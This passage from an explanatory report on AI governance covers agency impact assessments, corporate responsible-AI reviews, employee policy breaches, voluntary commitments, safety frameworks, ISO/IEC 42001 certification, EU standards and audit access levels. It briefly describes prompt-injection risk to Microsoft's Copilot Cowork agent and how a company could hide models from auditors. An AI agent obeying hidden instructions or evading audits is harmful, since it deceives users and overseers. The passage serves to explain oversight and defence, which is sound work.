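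The strictest rules apply whenever the inherent rating is high, even if the team promises good safeguards. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requirements, the team must report the screener to the accountable official, with the reasons for the rating, the proposed safeguards and the residual risks. A designated board or senior executive then governs the screener. If the department decides to go ahead, it must tell the agency and review the screener at least every 12 months.

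This is still first-party assessment, because the department rates its own risk, and a rating of "medium" would spare it most of this work. The Digital Transformation Agency learns of a high-risk system after the department has decided to deploy it, which is a much weaker requirement than the public approval that Green proposes.

The policy is too new for good evidence on whether departments obey it. In January 2026, the Department of Social Services' *AI Transparency Statement* listed the assessment of AI uses as "in development", with a target date of 1 December 2026. This is evidence of a gap between rule and practice but not of disobedience, because a department needs time to build such a process. An online tracker of these statements marks several of the department's sentences as template language, including the one that identifies its accountable official. Shared wording is weak evidence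 of disobedience, since departments that follow the same rules have good reason to describe them the same way.

### What a company's own review can change

Microsoft has more of a record to examine. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes the recently rewritten version of its internal policy, the Responsible AI Standard. Staff may not deploy AI for "restricted" uses. A specialist team conducts a "Sensitive Use" review of any proposal that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A CV screener would probably need this review because it could seriously affect applicants' life opportunities.

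Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, went through this review. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, identified the main risks, including that hidden instructions in a web page or document might hijack the agent. The developers tested for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork must now get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original request already gave permission, and it will not evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June.

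The review evidently shaped Cowork, but it is harder to tell how much safer it made the product. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these problems, without giving a figure or saying what it compared Cowork with. The approval step is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, given how much overreach people approved in Yan's experiment.

A better sign that a policy affects a company's decisions is that the company accepts disadvantages to follow it. A Microsoft team testing an image generator found that it might add children to a picture when the user had not asked for any. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures.

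Most of Microsoft's other figures measure activity. In the year to June 2026 it handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, and 99% of employees have completed conduct training that covers responsible AI. It also has incident-response playbooks for 13 topics, a council of senior executives that meets quarterly, and a board committee that hears regularly from the programme's leaders. The number of proposals that reviewers blocked or sent back would be more informative than any of these.

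### What employees do

Many workplaces have no such policy, or have one that staff do not know about. The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), for which the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Its workplace figures describe different groups of people, so they are easy to misquote.

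| Finding | Share | Who the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Employer has a policy guiding the use of generative AI | 34% | Employees |
| Employer bans generative AI | 6% | Employees |
| Employer has neither | 41% | Employees |
| Don't know | 19% | Employees |
| Employer provides training in responsible AI | About half in advanced economies, about 70% in emerging ones | Employees of organisations that use AI |
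| Have used AI in ways that break their employer's policies | Almost half | Employees who use AI |

The midpoint of the two training figures is about 60%. It covers only organisations that use AI and counts training that employers offer, whether or not anyone attends, so it is not the share of workers who have had the training. Only 47% of all employees reported any training or education in AI or a related field.

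The breaches included uploading sensitive company information, such as sales or customer data, to public AI tools. They were more common among people whose employer had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy on it (56%) than among those whose employer had no policy (33%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective and that a policy alone does not guarantee compliance.

The second conclusion is safe, but the figures do not show that policies make behaviour worse. Employees without a policy have fewer rules to break. The figures also cover only employees who use AI. In a workplace that bans generative AI, many of those employees are ignoring the ban, while colleagues who obey it are left out. An employer may also write a policy because its staff use AI heavily.

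There is modest evidence that good governance helps. Employees who reported more of it at work were somewhat more likely to check AI output and consider its limits (a coefficient of 0.11), though knowledge of AI was a much stronger predictor (0.41). People with AI training were more likely to engage critically with AI, but also more likely to use it carelessly or inappropriately, even after accounting for how often they used it.

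Surveys from 2026 suggest little has improved. LexisNexis, which sells information services and AI tools to professionals, found that 53% of those it surveyed used generative AI without formal approval. About 30% knew of an AI policy at their organisation, while 28% said there was none and 42% were unsure. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, reported in HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, 76% used AI tools they had found for themselves and 21% had clear guidelines for their own role.

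Some employers do enforce their rules. Digital Today reports that 72% of office workers in a survey for the software company PagerDuty secretly used banned AI. More than half of the breaches that employers discovered led to informal guidance, and 48% led to formal discipline. The Australian respondents were 250 office workers in non-technical jobs at large companies, so the results may not apply to a small retailer. Companies with a commercial interest commissioned much of this research, and none of these surveys is directly comparable with the Melbourne study.

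### Promises to the White House

AI developers also make promises about their own conduct. In 2023, 15 companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous behaviour, sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run a copy of the model.

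Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with enough public evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

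The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but with eleven companies on zero and none above 66.7%, it could not exceed 20.8%.) They did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, at 92%, but half of them met this commitment automatically because they made no models that produce either.

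A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might reasonably keep its security arrangements secret. But the scoring was generous when a company's conduct was mixed. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since companies may have been doing many of these things already. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the commitments themselves, which were vague and came with no way of monitoring them.

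### Safety frameworks at frontier developers

Several frontier developers have since published more specific policies, usually called safety frameworks. A developer identifies capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It commits to testing its models against these thresholds and adding protections when a model reaches one. Some developers also pledged to pause if a model came too close to a threshold.

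Companies mostly decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, criticises how several companies handle this. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can overrule it. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure that makes the decision to release a model depend on whether it has crossed a threshold.

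Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Some revisions add detail. Microsoft's early 2026 update, for example, clarified how it tracks the risk of people losing control of a model. Others weaken or remove commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all retreated from pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

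A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may simply give the lead to a careless one. But if every company waits for the others, nobody stops. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that well-funded rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. They did not define what would trigger a pause or who would judge. A pledge that depends on everyone else also gives outsiders less information, because any company can make it with almost no sacrifice. A pledge to pause alone comes close to meeting Spence's condition for an informative signal, because it is hardest on a company with poor safeguards, which would have to stop soonest.

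For the July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They drew on public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. The table shows the results beside the White House scores, for the companies that signed those commitments.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Overall index grade, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
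|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | B− | B |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | C (2.01) | C | C− |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | – | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− (0.87) | D− | D− |
| xAI | – | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | F | F |

Wang and colleagues checked companies against their own promises, while the index grades them against the experts' view of good practice, with each expert choosing how much weight to give each indicator. Companies can also earn credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence, so a low grade partly reflects disagreement with the institute. Even so, the companies that do best in both assessments have published the most about what they do, which both methods reward.

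### Policies for show

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic explanation of why organisations adopt rules they do not follow. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them, and that having these structures brings legitimacy whether or not they improve the work. When official rules get in the way of the work, organisations keep the two separate and avoid inspecting the work too closely, so that the gap does not show. This is symbolic adoption, and it does not require dishonesty. The retailer's directors might sincerely approve an AI policy because customers and investors ask for one, while its recruiters, with two hundred scores to get through, never open it.

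The harsher charge of "ethics washing" is that a company publishes ethical principles to look good or to persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 against the EU's official ethics guidelines for AI. He had served on the expert group that wrote them and had seen the group drop the idea of non-negotiable "red lines".

An organisation's motives are hard to prove, but a gap between its policy and its practice is sometimes visible. The index's reviewers rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonably well, but found that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company. The workplace surveys are more ambiguous. If one employee in five cannot confirm that a policy exists, it is probably not guiding much behaviour, but the organisation may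 have communicated it poorly rather than written it for show.

The main reply to both charges is that a company can be held to a promise even if it made the promise cynically. An engineer whose manager wants to skip a safety review can point to the published policy, and so can outsiders. Critics could accuse developers of weakening their pause pledges only because the developers had published them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Responsible AI Principles*, a commentary on Microsoft's published commitments, suggests that abandoning those commitments could count as deception.

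The FTC has done this with privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had broken the resulting order.

Courts are less receptive to claims based on vague promises. In 2017 an American appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders that the company had misled them by promoting an ethics code that its chief executive then broke. The court held that such a code expresses aspirations. A company that fears being held legally to its promises therefore has a reason to keep them vague, and many AI principles are at least as general as Hewlett-Packard's code.

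Wang and colleagues recommend that companies set a specific goal in each commitment, state what evidence would show they have met it, and report on their progress, for example after six months. If the retailer promises to tell every applicant when software has scored their CV, one applicant who never received the notice can show that it broke its promise.

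## What do international AI standards require, and what does a certificate prove?

A company that writes its own AI policy decides how demanding to make it. An international standard limits that choice, because other people write the requirements and an outside auditor can check whether the company meets them. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, published in December 2023.

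### How experts agree on a standard

National standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), develop ISO and IEC standards through technical committees, as ISO (2025) explains. The AI committee is SC 42. Each national body sends experts, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the result. The experts draft the text in working groups, the national bodies comment on successive drafts, and each participating country then casts one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of those votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

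ISO defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from any important interest on a substantial issue. This doesn't require unanimity, but a well-organised minority can still hold up a text. Drafters can easily settle a dispute over how much bias is too much by leaving out the number and having each organisation set and justify its own limit. One standard can then serve both a hospital and a bank, but two organisations can also meet the same requirement with very different limits.

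### ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause

ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. Clauses 1 to 3 give background and clauses 4 to 10 set out the requirements, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What are the ISO 42001 requirements*. The requirement clauses have the same structure as ISO's other management standards, as Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* points out, so a company already certified for information security can reuse much of its paperwork. The table shows what each clause might mean for the provider of the CV screener.

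| Clause | What the organisation must do | At the screener's provider |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide what the management system covers and whose interests matter | The provider includes the team that builds the screener, and lists employers, applicants and regulators |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The directors approve the policy and name a manager for the screener |
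| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, choose safeguards and set objectives | The team identifies unfair rejection as a risk and plans a test for it |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | The provider trains its testers and keeps their results |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments when something important changes | The team tests each new version before release |
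| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and report to management | A colleague from another team checks that the tests took place |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | After a complaint, the team fixes the screener and the test that missed the fault |

Clause 6 contains most of what is specific to AI. It treats risk assessment and impact assessment separately. The risk assessment covers anything that could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives, and the impact assessment covers what a system could do to individuals, groups and society. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42005, explains how to carry out an impact assessment, including how to record a system's intended uses, its foreseeable misuse and the people it could affect. It contains only guidance, so companies cannot be certified against it.

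Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, or specific safeguards. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A controls list* groups them under nine objectives covering policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, system development, data, transparency, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex B gives advice on implementing the controls.

An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It must write a statement of applicability that justifies including or leaving out each one, as Mohandas explains in a guide for the professional network Women in CyberSecurity. The retailer buys its screener, so it could reasonably leave out controls on designing AI systems. The provider could not easily justify leaving out the controls on data. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore have different safeguards, and a buyer who sees only the certificate won't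 know which safeguards each company has.

### Getting and keeping a certificate

The company first agrees with a certification body which products, offices and teams the certificate will cover. The auditors then review the company's documents to see whether it is ready for the main audit. In that audit, usually on site, they interview staff and check a sample of records against the written procedures. For example, they might pick five releases of the screener and ask for the bias test on each.

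A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. One missing test record would probably be minor, and the company can get its certificate once the auditors accept its plan to correct the problem. A major nonconformity, such as having no bias tests, casts doubt on whether the management system works, and the company must correct it before it can be certified. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and carry out a fuller one before renewal. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate before it expires.

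Auditors check only a sample, so they can miss failures, and certifiers that compete on price have a reason to keep the sample small. If the provider has many releases and skipped the bias test on 10% of them, auditors who check five at random have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding at least one missing test. If they check twenty, the chance is 88%.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is meant to make these audits more consistent. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It covers conflicts of interest, the technical knowledge auditors need, and how to calculate the length of an audit, with worked examples. ISO says it is for both certifiers and the accreditation bodies that assess them. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says the standard sets specific competence criteria because the market is new.

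UKAS watches a certifier audit a real client before accrediting it. In September 2025 it was doing this in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to completing UKAS's first round of assessments, and another 12 were working through their applications. But UKAS is checking how well the certifier audits management systems, so accreditation and certification don't necessarily involve testing the AI.

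### A certified provider with a discriminatory tool

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that an organisation runs a process for managing AI, not that a particular model is accurate, fair or safe.

Suppose the provider's procedure compares the screener's pass rates for men and women, and for white and ethnic minority applicants. In each comparison, the lower rate must be at least 80% of the higher one, a common American rule of thumb. The team tests the screener on 2,000 past applicants.

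| Applicants | Number | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| White women | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Ethnic minority men | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Ethnic minority women | 500 | 160 | 32% |

The screener passes 41% of women and 50% of men, a ratio of 82%. It also passes 41% of ethnic minority applicants and 50% of white applicants. It therefore meets both limits, and the manager signs the release. Yet ethnic minority women pass at 64% of the rate of all other applicants. If they had passed at the same rate as the others, 90 more of them would have got through.

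The auditors find a written procedure, a completed test and a signature, and report no nonconformity. A more thorough auditor might ask why the impact assessment left out combinations of sex and ethnicity. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum gap between groups and does not require auditors to run the screener themselves.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in European standard-setting, says in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that a company can follow every standardised step for detecting and reducing bias, "and then the harm may still be there".

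The certificate still has some value to the retailer. If the retailer's recruiters notice the gap and complain, the provider must look for the cause, and next year's auditors can check that the provider did. An uncertified provider might have no test records. Before relying on the certificate, the retailer should check that it covers the team that built the screener, read the statement of applicability, and ask for tests of the screener itself.

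### What older certificates changed

Researchers have studied ISO's older management standards for much longer. ISO 14001, on environmental management, is a close parallel because it too requires a process, and it sets no limit on pollution. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, compared American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for past emissions, past compliance with the law and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to become certified. The "weak sword" of the title is a scheme in which outsiders audit the members but the public does not see the results.

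In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Matching cannot rule out that better-run companies were more likely to seek certificates. If they were, a certificate would still be useful to the retailer as a signal of good management. The benefits to the companies were clearer than the benefits to their workers' safety, which is a reason for caution about benefits to job applicants, who are outside the company.

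Averages also hide companies that get certified and then carry on as before. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann's *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011) found that facilities with ISO 14001 certificates varied in how thoroughly they applied the standard in daily work, and that those that applied it well had better environmental performance than those that applied it poorly. Both groups had passed an audit, so the certificate alone did not reveal which facilities had adopted the standard only symbolically.

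It would be hard to repeat this research for AI. American factories must report many toxic emissions to a public register, so researchers could compare certified and uncertified sites using figures that did not come from the certifiers. No equivalent register exists for hiring tools' error rates or gaps between groups. ISO/IEC 42001 is also too new to have a long record. Early holders include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, whose first certificate covered four named services. Their certificates show that large AI companies want this credential, but not whether the companies' products became safer after certification.

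### Guidance from NIST and a private standard for agents

Organisations can also follow a framework that offers no certificate, such as the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Its four functions are "govern" (policies and responsibilities), "map" (a system's purpose, setting and possible harms), "measure" (testing and tracking those harms) and "manage" (deciding what to do about them). For the screener, mapping would identify disabled applicants as a group at risk, measuring would compare their pass rates with other applicants', and managing might mean taking them out of automated scoring.

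NIST's framework is free and voluntary, and lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. A small company can therefore use the parts it needs without paying an auditor. But a provider that advertises its "alignment with NIST" is making a first-party claim, which a careless provider can make just as easily.

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, puts more emphasis on testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, developed the standard. AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination. In SOC 2, an independent accountant reports on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over areas such as privacy and confidentiality. The more demanding version covers whether the controls worked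 over a period of months, not only whether they were well designed on one day.

SOC 2 was not designed to test whether someone can trick an agent into leaking a customer's data. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agent and repeats them every quarter, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Quarterly tests give more current results than a yearly audit would, but a provider that updates its agent every week will still be selling an untested version most of the time.

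Avani Desai runs Schellman, one of the seven certifiers in UKAS's first round, and so has a commercial interest in demand for this work. Desai calls the joint offering promising but warns that better methods cannot guarantee credible results unless the assessors are competent and independent. AIUC, which owns the private standard, has an interest in both insurance and certification. An insurer has a reason to make the tests hard because it pays for agents' failures, but a company that earns money from certificates has a reason to make them easy enough to sell.

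### Standards with legal effect in Europe

In the EU, following a harmonised standard can change a company's legal position. A harmonised standard, written at the European Commission's request, turns a law's requirements into technical specifications. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI standards. Once the Commission has cited a finished standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, anyone who complies with it gains a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then bear the burden of proving that the system does not comply. A provider may meet the law without following the standard, but it must then show that it complies.

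The Commission asked for standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- the quality of datasets
- record-keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and the European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, it cited basic differences between the standard's management system and the one Article 17 requires, both in their purpose and in what they mean by "risk". ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which are normally the organisation's own, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A screener that rejects good applicants without anyone noticing might pose little risk to its provider's objectives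 but a serious risk to the applicants. Neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 includes the strategy for legal compliance that Article 17 also requires (BSI, 2026).

CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote EN 18286, the first standard made to support the AI Act, and approved it in June 2026. The Commission cited it in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, so it now gives a presumption of conformity. EN 18286 still covers the provider's organisation, so a provider that follows it must separately show that its screener meets the law's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything".

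The other standards are late. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. That October CEN and CENELEC agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and to allow publication without the usual final vote if an earlier vote had gone well. They aimed for the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay as one reason for amending the AI Act.

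These product standards could do more for applicants than a management standard can. The Commission's checklist for reviewing them calls for reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements on the product rather than on the company's competence. Experts may find it hard to meet these criteria when writing standards for fairness. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

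### Does industry write its own rules?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that the companies being regulated are writing the details of the rules. It used LinkedIn profiles and other public sources to identify 143 people who said they took part in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

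Companies can influence the committee in two ways that a small charity cannot. The committee works by consensus, so it matters how many experts share a view. A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch, and its employees can then speak as experts from different countries. One anonymous participant described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have "the same line manager". Companies that already have an internal policy can also offer it as a first draft, which makes the eventual standard easier for them to meet.

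The Commission replies that the work needs technical expertise, much of which is in industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also disputes the campaigners' account of who sits on the committee. In a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, more than half the experts came from civil society, public authorities and universities or were independent. But two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority. Neither count is reliable, because the campaigners could find only people who advertise their role, and the questionnaire's "independent" experts may include consultants, whom the campaigners counted with industry. The Commission has no official figures because the committee's membership list does not record employers.

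Other interests do hold some influential positions. An association of small businesses leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. The consumer organisation ANEC, which receives EU funding, has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission also reviews each standard before citing it, and its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 shows that it does not simply accept what industry already uses. But its officials are not allowed to rewrite the technical content, and a final review cannot easily restore an option that the drafters dropped two years earlier.

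Outsiders have trouble judging the dispute because so much of the process is confidential. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this public interest does not extend to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In a decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but made non-binding suggestions for how the Commission could press the standards bodies to be more open.

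## How is an independent audit of an AI system carried out?

Auditors can certify the provider of a CV-screening tool without running the tool, so finding out what it does requires an audit of the system itself. *Auditing large language models* (2023), by Jakob Mökander and colleagues, divides audits of these models, the technology behind chatbots, into three types. A governance audit examines how the developer makes decisions and manages risk. A model audit tests the model before anyone builds it into a product. An application audit examines a product that uses the model, including its effects on people over time.

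Suppose the provider built its screener on a language model from a frontier developer. A governance audit might find that the developer released the model before its safety team had finished testing. A model audit might find that the model scores the same CV lower under a Nigerian name. Even if the model treats names equally, an application audit could find that the screener discriminates because the provider told it to prefer applicants who live near the warehouse.

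Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor might approve a developer's well-controlled public chatbot and never learn of an internal model with fewer safeguards. They therefore want auditors to assess the whole company. They also argue that an audit of a product is fully credible only if someone has audited the model underneath it.

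### From claim to opinion

An audit starts from a claim, such as "our screener doesn't discriminate by sex or ethnicity". The auditor needs criteria to test the claim against, and the choice of criteria can decide the result. The screener in the earlier example meets the 80% limit when the auditor checks sex and ethnicity separately, but fails when the auditor compares each combination of the two. The law may specify what the auditor measures, as New York City's does for hiring tools. Otherwise, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, and ideally to register them before seeing any results.

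The auditor and the provider then agree on which version of the screener, which jobs and what period the audit will cover. The report should list whatever they leave out and explain why. Auditors also need the freedom to widen the scope, since they may discover halfway through, for example, that the provider runs a second version for its largest customer.

The contract also sets out which data, systems and staff the auditor can access, and how the auditor will protect them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. When financial auditors cannot get the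 evidence they need, they qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

Auditors gather evidence from documents, interviews, logs and their own tests, and use each to check the others. For example, the written procedure of a CV screener's provider might require a bias test before every release. A tester might mention in an interview that the team was in a hurry in March, and the log might show that the team ran March's test a week after the release. The auditor then confirms that the screener is the version customers use, and tests it. Auditors keep their test CVs secret, because a provider that had them could train the screener to pass.

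The company sees the findings in draft. It can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, but it should not choose the conclusions. The provider might object, for instance, that the sample included applicants for driving jobs who had no licence. The auditor would remove them, recalculate, and record both the objection and the change. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models. It published its original review, an updated one and an account of the differences, and expected Anthropic to amend the report. According to METR, the evidence for the updated review included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

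Auditors state in their opinion how much confidence their work supports. Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, they rely mostly on enquiries and analysis, and conclude only that nothing they saw suggests the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to conclude that the claim is right. An auditor who only read the provider's test results could say, "We found nothing to suggest that the gap exceeds the limit." One who also tested the screener thoroughly could say, "In our opinion, the gap is within the limit." A retailer could easily mistake the first statement for the second. Neither is a guarantee, although much of the public believes that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud.

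The board should get the full report, and outsiders should get a version without trade secrets. The auditor then needs to return to check whether the screener has been fixed, rather than rely on a promise to fix it.

### What access changes

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a system. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. If the system scores CVs, for example, the auditor can change the name on a CV and see whether the score changes, but not why. The auditor may also never think to test the CV that would reveal the worst fault.

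Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights. The auditor can then search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, or retrain it to see whether a dangerous ability the developer suppressed comes back.

"Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, internal test results and staff. An auditor with this access might learn that the provider trained its screener on ten years of decisions by recruiters who favoured men, or that it found a gap between groups and left it out of its report. Querying the screener could not show that the provider had found the gap and left it out. For a small provider's screener, these records may be more useful than the weights, because an auditor needs a method for interpreting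 weights before they can learn anything from them.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. To reduce this risk, an auditor can work on the company's premises or on a monitored laptop, as advisers sometimes do before a merger. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's confidential material. According to Brundage and colleagues, they tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

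### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method into four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, mostly through queries, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them, including about its training and other systems |
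| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the models' workings, full safety documents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions, as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
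| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

A level-one audit can find a glaring gap between a company's policy and its documents. Auditors generally need a level-two audit to find a gap between the documents and what staff do. Even at level two, a company could probably hide a model from the auditors if it tried.

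In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called level one the peak of current practice because only a few recent assessments had reached it. Most assessors could only query a model, and only for a few days or weeks. They rarely if ever saw its training data or internals. Developers sometimes updated a model during a test, which invalidated the earlier results. Some professions would not call a level-one engagement an audit.

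Levels three and four depend on technology that does not yet work well enough. To show that a company has no secret models, auditors would have to account for all its computing power, which is technically hard. Level four also requires chips that can prove what they have been running, and records that the company cannot alter without detection. It is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues thought level three might be possible in early 2027 and level four in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI and would gain from demand for deeper audits.

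### Outside assessors at frontier developers in 2026

METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms of an assessment can vary, even between the same assessor and company. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

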